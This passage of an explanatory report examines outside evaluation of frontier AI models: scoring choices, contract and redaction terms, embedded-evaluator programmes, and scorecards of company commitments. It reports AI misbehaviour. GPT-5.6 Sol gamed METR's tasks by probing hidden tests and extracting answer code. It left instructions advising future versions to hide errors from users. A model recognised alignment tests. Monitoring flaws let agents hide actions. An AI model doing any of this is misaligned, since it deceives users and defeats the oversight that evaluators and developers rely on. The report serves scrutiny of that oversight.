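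The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If she had asked 30 questions ten times each, and the chatbot always treated the same question the same way, she would have only 30 independent attempts, and the limit would be about 10%.

Even with 300 independent attempts, the limit applies only to attempts like those she made. Her prompts were all in English, so the limit doesn't cover prompts in Welsh. If she never asked the chatbot to correct flawed instructions, that trick might work every time. "No failures in 300 attempts" is therefore of little use to a reader who doesn't know what the attempts were.

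### Eleven hours or 270

An evaluator who fully describes her methods may still have to make a scoring decision that changes the result, as METR had to when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

METR was measuring the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

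METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its interim submissions to get information about the hidden tests used to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depends heavily on how it scores such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
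|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, because the model hasn't done the task as set. But a model that cheats might have been able to do the work honestly, so the resulting estimate of 11.3 hours may be too low. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for finding an answer that a person would have had to work out.

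Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. This judgement may well be right, but it depends partly on evidence from OpenAI, and a reader who saw only "11.3 hours" would not know that.

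Readers' impression of Sol depends heavily on which of these figures they see, because the highest is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer reports that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. The scoring decision mattered less for an earlier model, GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI, excluding GPT-5.4's cheating reduced METR's estimate from about 13 hours to about six.

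OpenAI recommends that evaluators show which successes they disqualified and how much the result depends on those decisions. METR gave all three estimates and examples of the cheating. It also warned that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another team might get different figures from the same model.

The cheating was also evidence about the model's behaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported such open misbehaviour, because this suggested OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

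### Who approves the text

METR's report on Sol opens with a notice that METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team required review and approval of the text. METR put the same notice on its earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

In a footnote to the Sol report, METR explains its informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check for confidential information but would not judge METR's conclusions about risk. METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

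The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 show how much depends on that understanding. OpenAI describes its review as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy. But the excerpt on research publications requires OpenAI's written approval without limiting its reasons for refusing or setting a deadline for a reply. Unpublished parts of the contracts may include such terms.

Whether a model's output is confidential depends partly on when the evaluator wants to publish. OpenAI treats the output as confidential if it has not released that version of the model to the general public by the proposed publication date. An evaluator who tested the final checkpoint may therefore be able to publish more after launch. Findings from a helpful-only version would presumably stay confidential, because OpenAI doesn't release that version. These findings may matter most, since they show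 what someone could get from the model by defeating its safeguards.

Another excerpt, apparently from a different agreement, ends the duty of confidentiality two years after OpenAI discloses the information, by which time OpenAI may have replaced the model several times. Trade secrets stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. The excerpt also exempts non-commercial research on versions that OpenAI has made generally available, and lets researchers disclose information when a law or court requires it.

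A right of approval gives the developer the most control, because it lets the developer block the whole report. If the developer may only redact confidential information, the evaluator can publish the rest, though how much it can publish depends on who decides what is confidential.

Letting the developer delay publication makes sense while engineers fix a flaw that attackers could use. But without a time limit, the developer can withhold the report until nobody uses the model any more. A contract can prevent this by setting a date after which the evaluator may publish everything except the working attack.

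Evaluators should also have the right to disclose that the developer removed something from the report. They can do this without revealing confidential information, and without the disclosure, readers may assume the redacted report contains everything the evaluator wanted to publish. Evaluators should state whether the missing information affects the conclusions.

### The negotiations of October 2026

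In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". That month AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) also called for evaluators who work inside the companies to have full editorial control.

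In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two unnamed people familiar with the discussions. They said the companies feared that embedded evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals, and that both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

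Anthropic replied that the description was not accurate for all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while those firms learned how its models operate and built a working relationship with it.

OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

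Anthropic's reply confirms part of the story, because the right to approve a new firm's reports is significant control. That right also gives the firm a reason to soften its first reports, since Anthropic will decide whether to publish them and perhaps whether to give the firm more freedom later. Anthropic could fairly say that a new firm is more likely to reveal a secret by accident, but it could redact the secret.

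The terms in OpenAI's reply are better than the approval clause it published in 2025, if OpenAI applies them to ordinary evaluations as well as embedded ones. But OpenAI's contracts define confidential information to include nearly everything an evaluator learns about the company through the work, as well as the evaluator's own results. If OpenAI can redact all of that, it can change what the public learns even without the right to approve the full text. It's also unclear who decides whether a redaction is "major".

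Reuters was describing negotiations, so the final contracts may differ from what either side wanted in early October. It also saw an existing contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

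### What a developer or evaluator may rightly withhold

The Canadian institute's guidance for the AAIMES Network gives good reasons to withhold three kinds of material. Evaluators shouldn't publish dangerous material, such as correct answers to questions about making a weapon, or instructions for a working attack. They should also keep back a large share of their test questions, because future models may train on anything public.

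In each case, she can still publish made-up examples, a general description of an attack, and an explanation of how she wrote and checked the questions. The Canadian institute also recommends giving developers and governments more detail than the public.

None of the three reasons is commercial. OpenAI's playbook, by contrast, makes its reporting list subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns". Trade secrets deserve some protection, because developers will share less with evaluators they expect to reveal their methods. METR calls it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for sensitive intellectual property. A reader can usually understand a filter's failure rate without knowing how the developer trained the filter.

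A trade secret may also be the best evidence about a risk. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. In METR's review of automated research at Anthropic, for example, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest a partial solution for details too dangerous to publish: the developer gives them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and prints that body's statement in its report. The same approach could work for trade secrets. The statement would need to be specific. "The institute read all 100 questions and found that they match this description" would help a reader much more than "the institute reviewed our work".

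### How to spot selective reporting

A system card can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is accurate. Readers can first check whether the developer reports results both with and without safeguards, since McCaslin and colleagues note that some reports give only the results with safeguards on.

Readers can then compare the card with the previous model's to see whether the developer has dropped or changed a test. For o3, OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice answers in ProtocolQA, the laboratory test, with open-ended ones to make it harder and more realistic. That may have improved the test, but it meant nobody could directly compare the new scores with scores on the published version. McCaslin and colleagues found that companies have also compared their models with rivals' outdated scores, though in reports on general ability, not on danger.

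A fair summary includes awkward results. In its playbook, OpenAI described a test in which Apollo Research suggested to GPT-5.5 that high scores might stop its release or lead OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered almost everything correctly, which suggests that it wasn't deliberately underperforming. But Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in 52% of these samples that the model had identified the test as an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison samples. OpenAI reported both findings, so readers could see why the high scores might not be a reliable guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere.

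The best way to check a developer's summary is to compare it with the evaluator's own report. In November 2025 OpenAI wrote that the outside reviewers of its gpt-oss experiment had highlighted "decision-relevant gaps which were addressed as a part of the recommendation feedback loop". A reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had dealt with all the important criticisms.

METR's report from the month before gives a different impression, since METR counted only eight of its 17 recommendations as fully implemented. OpenAI wasn't hiding the disagreement. It mentioned in its November post that its paper and system card recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected others. But the post gave no numbers, so readers had to look elsewhere to learn how many OpenAI had left out.

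Readers can't make this comparison when the evaluator has published nothing, and they shouldn't take silence as agreement, because confidentiality rules might prevent an evaluator from saying that it disagrees with a system card. METR, for example, tells its staff not to use non-public information when commenting on developers. Staff refer to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda", and METR warns them that even confirming they lack access to a model can reveal something.

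## Placing evaluators inside the company

An outside evaluator sees what the developer sends her, and she can ask for more only if she knows it exists. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access to its internal systems and staff, so she can come across things that nobody thought to send.

Suppose a developer's risk report states that a filter checks every conversation for questions about a dangerous chemical. An outside evaluator with a test account can confirm that the filter works on that account. An embedded evaluator might read a message that the outside evaluator would never have asked for, in which an engineer complains that the filter has been off for one large customer since March.

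### The September pledges

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would mainly check whether the company followed its safety practices and kept its commitments. They would also report incidents and help judge whether finished models, and the training that produces them, are aligned.

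Embedded evaluators were the first step in Amodei's plan to slow the rate at which companies make their models more capable. A company that agreed to go slower would want to know that its rivals were doing the same. He wrote that the evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company was following the practices it claimed to follow (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). He also admitted that although Anthropic's own reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

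OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called independent evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would have them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Amodei promised evaluators freedom from "editorial control" over what they publish, and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

"Employee-like" access is a vague term because employees' access varies so much. An accountant at an AI company, for example, presumably can't read the training code. OpenAI also said in September that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing starts, as Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported. That is normal for an outside evaluation, but it could defeat much of the purpose of an embedded one, because an evaluator who discovers a broken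 filter while investigating something else should be able to follow it up.

### What evaluators asked for

That month, evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's models. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation.

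METR made more specific proposals on 14 October. It wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR had run into such problems in 2025, when it managed only one staff interview at Anthropic before publishing, and its gpt-oss review came out long after the model.

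METR also gave a better definition of employee-like access. Mother Jones quotes its view that independent researchers should ideally have access to code and computing systems "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". That would include the training code and the company's simulation tools. Under this definition, an evaluator who studies monitoring would get the same access as the company's own monitoring researchers, and a developer couldn't meet it by giving her the access of an employee in an unrelated job, such as accounting.

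The companies wanted protections of their own. Reuters reported in October that the measures under discussion included having employees observe embedded evaluators as they worked, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second measure is reasonable if it applies to individuals, but applied to whole organisations, it would have forced METR to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and METR has since made agreements with both. Constant observation would probably do more damage, because an engineer who thinks her company's filter is broken will be less frank about it if a colleague is listening.

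### Anthropic's programme

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic was encouraging its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks.

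Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture stay off limits. An evaluator of AI risk can probably manage without the first two, but withholding the architecture, the basic design of the model, is more debatable. Developers currently catch a good deal of misbehaviour by reading what a model writes as it reasons. A new design could let the model do more of that reasoning internally, where nobody can read it, and METR would need to know about that change.

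Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work for other companies could leak its models' design. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. But METR may not know that a detail matters until it has seen it.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require redactions within narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can object publicly if it thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

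On paper, these terms are among the best METR has had, but their value depends on which categories of information they cover. Anthropic regards details of its training and computing power as trade secrets, and those details are central to judging how fast the company is automating its research. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November review of that subject, though the new terms may not have applied to it.

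The six evaluators also work apart from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the same information. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also stops the six from showing a puzzling result to colleagues outside the group and limits how well METR can check their work before publishing it.

METR is the only evaluator with employee-like access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute in public. The top tier, which METR is in, has similar publication rights and adds the employee-like access.

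SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. SecureBio therefore has the same reason as any new evaluator to soften its first reports.

Anthropic was also in talks with other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face. It has said that outside evaluation needs four things. Evaluators should be expert enough to recognise when an evaluation has gone wrong, for example because a model is only pretending to be aligned. They should have no stake in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. They also need access that extends to training and safeguards, and the freedom to publish.

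METR, which takes no payment from Anthropic, comes close to meeting all four conditions. SecureBio doesn't yet have the freedom to publish. Faculty, whose partnership is at an early stage, will struggle to meet the condition on financial dependence while its parent company, Accenture, sells services built around Claude.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its programme to bank supervision. A large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider can, so regulators station examiners in its offices. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect.

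Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks Anthropic's arrangement compares poorly with bank supervision. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks get teams of resident examiners, who draw on decades of experience. Krell expects METR's six evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and he warns against treating a few findings as assurance about the whole company.

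Krell is right about the numbers, though security firms may gain from a fashion for auditing. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so a team of six is already more than a tenth of them. It could not send teams of that size to many more developers.

A small team can still use its time well by picking 30 factual claims at random from a risk report and tracing each one back to the company's records. If a tenth of the claims in a long report were wrong, the team would find at least one error about 96% of the time. A developer that didn't know which claims the team would pick would have to be careful with all of them. Sampling wouldn't reveal what the report left out, so the team would still need to read internal messages and talk to staff.

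The more important difference is legal power. Bank examiners work for regulators that can order a bank to change its practices, and the bank can't make them leave. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, and no law requires Anthropic to let it stay. However, METR is better placed to inform the public because it can publish, whereas American regulators keep most of what their examiners write about a bank confidential.

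Critics of private auditors think only governments can do this job properly, according to Tom's Hardware France's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. They point to the conflicts of interest that have troubled accountancy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation on the most advanced models and makes embedded evaluators one of its five principles. Evaluators with a legal right to be there would have less reason to worry about whether the company will invite them back.

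### OpenAI's summer exercise

OpenAI had tried embedded evaluation on a small scale before either pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research attacked the internal system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which "never left the premises".

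Working inside the company helped the researchers find a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They also found a potential way for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to get around security restrictions and act with its user's full permissions. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers hadn't verified the patches.

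OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had agreed to better terms, and its report marked where OpenAI had removed something. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

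### OpenAI's November pilots

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It had offered them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each group's access depends on the question it is answering. The table compares these arrangements with Anthropic's. In reinforcement learning, which appears in METR's row, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing well.

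| Developer and evaluator | Question | Length | Access and contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | What are the company's risks, incidents and practices? | Ongoing | Roughly that of internal risk teams; staff encouraged to share information | No veto; narrow redactions that METR may dispute publicly |
| Anthropic, SecureBio | Is the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons sound? | Not reported | Limited to a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
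| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against their developer, and would OpenAI notice? | Four months | Agreed models, data and records; approved employees only | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
| OpenAI, METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Not reported | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Not reported |
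| OpenAI, Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Selected models, tests, results and researchers | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Goodfire | What happens inside models during training? | Not reported | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings; mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

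According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo is sending six people to assess four claims about "subversion", meaning a model covertly working against its developer. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes an earlier finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, had begun leaving instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Apollo will be able to read the available reasoning traces from reinforcement learning runs alongside the rewards the model received. If a model wrote that it would hide a mistake and then got a high reward, Apollo could see that the training had encouraged concealment.

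OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. That promise is useful but will be hard to enforce, because OpenAI could plausibly describe most details of its training as intellectual property.

OpenAI also chooses the employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. Apollo can't freely publish what those employees say. Suppose an approved engineer mentions that OpenAI's monitors were down for two days of a training run. Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish the finding if it can independently establish that the gap occurred. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI to attest to the gap. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

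Such a rule makes sense because engineers misremember things and sometimes repeat rumours. But it lets OpenAI decide whether Apollo can publish anything it learns in conversation and can't prove from other evidence. The rule could also expose the engineer. OpenAI knows whom Apollo may speak to, so if Apollo asks it to confirm a two-day gap, it might fairly easily guess who mentioned it.

METR's assessment covers misbehaviour in one very large training run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but the assessment doesn't cover problems that arise only in other runs. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope was "less expansive" than METR's proposal for an alignment assessment, which described a broad survey of misalignment. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of OpenAI's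 monitoring but haven't settled its scope.

Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Other evaluators rely on such tests, so a flaw in them would affect more than one report. The follow-on assessment is meant to include information on how OpenAI uses test results when deciding whether to release a model. No other pilot comes as close to examining how OpenAI makes decisions. But Transluce can't publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, and METR's Frontier Risk Report was largely about the risks from such models.

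Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor training runs and find faults in them. It will publish some of what it learns, but OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is a weaker independent check on the company than the work of the other three.

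### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She told NPR that interviews "help you find your blind spots" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an unapproved employee approaches an Apollo researcher, the researcher must involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. An engineer with a complaint about her managers would therefore have to accept that the company would hear about it.

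Von Arx also pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where its staff message one another. Complaints about a broken filter are likely to appear there long before anyone puts them in a formal document. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, added that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams.

According to thezvi, the biggest gap is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Amodei had listed that job first when he described what embedded evaluators were for. Testing how a model behaves reveals little about whether managers ignored a warning. The question was also becoming a legal one, as California had recently sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleged that the company's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability.

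OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations. It said the limits were meant to balance access with security, confidentiality, oversight, and the independence and integrity of the assessments. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't yet on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. The company told NPR that it expected to "deepen these relationships over time" and to share what it learned so that the industry could develop good practices.

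The lack of an industry standard is a poor excuse for OpenAI's pilots giving less access than Altman pledged. He had promised employee-like access, and OpenAI didn't need a standard to know that this includes Slack. Anthropic had announced much broader terms for METR a month earlier.

The security argument against giving evaluators access is stronger. An AI company's internal messages contain much that a rival or a foreign government would like to read, and attackers target evaluators too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believed that no sensitive information had been exposed. But these risks are a better reason to supervise evaluators while they read relevant Slack channels on an OpenAI laptop than to deny them access.

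Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, called METR's part in the pilots extremely narrow but thought the collaborations were a reasonable first step towards broader ones. Apollo described its own pilot as an ambitious first step towards broader rights of access and disclosure. OpenAI's next agreements will show whether it meant to go further. Transluce's second assessment is supposed to include broader access, and the scope of METR's monitoring assessment is still undecided.

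### Three dismissals

At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said in a statement on 1 October that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Geo News, *OpenAI firings*, 2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

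Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three fired researchers wrote in an open letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026) reports that they also denied being the source of a press article about security concerns. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors into the company.

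OpenAI responded on 9 October. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it forgave good-faith mistakes. It also said many of its researchers worked productively with outside safety organisations and it was finalising contracts with assessors.

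Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and the researchers can't easily prove that they didn't share something improperly. Both accounts could be partly true. Someone might break a confidentiality rule because he thought an evaluator needed the information, and the company might see only the broken rule.

Whoever is right, the dismissals could make embedded evaluation harder. OpenAI's staff know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute about sharing information, and two of the three say the company objected to their dealings with outside evaluators. A cautious engineer might now answer an assessor's questions as briefly as possible, or refer the questions to a manager. Wang warned that staff who worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

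Balesni later connected the dismissals to the November pilots. In the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. Altman had already promised employee-like access, so Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" He said nobody had a good answer. All three researchers have criticised the terms of the pilots, which they think make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. They have a grievance against the company, but they also know how its staff and outside investigators worked together in August.

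Written rules would help staff as well as evaluators. Apollo's list of approved contacts has serious faults, but an employee on it knows she may speak. Anthropic has told its staff to treat METR's team much like colleagues, with a few subjects off limits, which is easier to follow and lets far more people talk. Neither arrangement would do much to reassure an employee who thinks her company may later decide she said too much, so the protection from retaliation that evaluators asked for in their public letter would need to cover employees too.

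### Findings by the end of November

As of 23 November, METR had listed no findings from OpenAI's new pilots, but it is too early to draw conclusions from that. Apollo hasn't said when its four-month pilot begins, but it will run until at least mid-March 2027. Transluce could finish its first six weeks around the end of 2026. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. METR's reviews of Anthropic's August risk report came out on 20 October and 5 November, but they are poor evidence of what the embedded team can do, because METR had started the longer review two months before Anthropic announced the programme.

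The best evidence so far comes from two shorter exercises. In work published in March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. The METR and Redwood researchers did the same at OpenAI over three weeks in the summer. Six people may be too few to audit a whole company, but one or two with inside access found vulnerabilities that neither company's own staff had reported.

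## Checking whether the promises are kept

Most promises about outside testing came with no official way to check them. Academics and nonprofits have tried to check them, mainly by reading what companies publish about themselves. More recently, some governments have begun to turn the promises into legal duties.

### How to score a promise

In August 2025 Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 White House commitments, including Apple, which joined in 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company independently, and the whole team resolved their disagreements.

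The commitment on red teaming became three indicators. The table shows how Amazon did.

| Indicator | Evidence the researchers found | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming by the company's own staff | Amazon says its staff attack its AI systems by hand | 1 |
| Red teaming by outsiders | None | 0 |
| Attention to every risk listed in the commitment | Tests of safety, security, privacy and fairness, but none of whether a model can copy itself or what it can do with tools | 0 |

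Together the 16 companies earned 17 of a possible 48 marks, an average of 35%. Amazon earned one of its three, or 33%, and six companies earned none. Eight companies showed evidence of using outside red teamers, and seven showed evidence of red teaming by their own staff. Only Anthropic and OpenAI covered every listed risk.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so an average of 35% doesn't mean that the companies broke two-thirds of the promise. A company could have hired 50 chemists to attack its chatbot, told nobody, and scored zero without breaking its word, because the commitment didn't require it to publish anything about them. The scores also don't measure quality, so a company that brought in one outsider for an afternoon could earn the same score as one that brought in a hundred for months.

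Some marks are debatable. The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%. They found no evidence that Amazon used outside red teamers, but they note in the same table that Amazon reports using "external red teaming mechanisms" without giving the results. Counting that report as evidence would double Amazon's score to 67%, though the average for all 16 companies would rise only to 37.5%.

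The scores for protecting model weights contain a plainer mistake. The average is 17% in the paper's summary and 23% in its results, entirely because Palantir gets 0% in one place and 100% in the other. The averages are therefore more reliable than any one company's score on a single commitment.

Companies scored about as badly on the commitment on third-party reporting, which covers bounties for people who find flaws. The average was 34%, and half the companies scored zero. This result is more damning than the one for red teaming, because few people will report flaws to a programme they have never heard of, so a company that offers a bounty has a strong reason to advertise it.

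Companies can overstate how well they have kept their promises. Salesforce cited its bug bounty without specifying that it covered AI systems, and Wang and colleagues gave it no mark for the bounty. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information with governments and other companies by publishing material that anyone could read. Wang and colleagues didn't count those publications as information sharing, though Meta earned marks for sharing in other ways.

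### Four scorecards that disagree

Three more scorecards came out in December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses 65 criteria, based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to grade the safety frameworks that 12 companies published after the Seoul summit. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual project by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The Future of Life Institute, which surveyed developers about evaluators' access, also publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades developers' safety practices.

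| Scorecard | Main evidence | What it covers on outside testing | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Companies' publications | Whether outsiders attacked the models; whether bounties exist | Average 53%, highest 83% (OpenAI) |
| Stelling and colleagues | The text of safety frameworks | Whether the company promises open-ended red teaming and audits | Median 18%, highest 34% (Anthropic) |
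| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Companies' disclosures | Whether the company reports outside evaluations and gives enough detail to repeat its own tests | Average 40, highest 95 (IBM) |
| AI Safety Index | Public documents and a survey | Who tested the models, for how long and with what access | Highest grade C+ (Anthropic and OpenAI) |

Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic 80%, while Stelling and colleagues gave it 34%, largely because the two teams asked different questions. Wang's team looked for some public sign that a company had done what it promised. Stelling's team compared written policies with those of industries that have managed deadly risks for decades. That harsh standard only partly explains the low scores for frameworks, since a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

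Cohere is an example of why a reader might need both kinds of score. It earned a mark for having used outside red teamers, but its framework scored 8%, the lowest of the 12. The mark is evidence that outsiders have tested a Cohere model, but the framework gives little reason to expect particular safety measures in the future.

The White House study and the Transparency Index differ most on the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In the White House study, the six members had the six highest scores, averaging 74% against 41% for the other companies. In the Transparency Index, they scored in the middle, well below IBM. Membership could earn a company two of the White House study's 30 marks, for sharing information, but that explains less than seven points of the 34-point gap. The rest is probably because large developers do more safety work than smaller companies but are not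 more open about how they build their models.

IBM, which came first for transparency, got no marks for red teaming in the White House study. The two scores used evidence from different years, but both could be accurate even for the same year, because a company can publish a great deal about its training data and little about who red-teamed its model.

All these researchers work from what companies publish or choose to tell them. Unlike an embedded evaluator, none of them can check whether the chemistry filter was on.

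### When a company changes its promise

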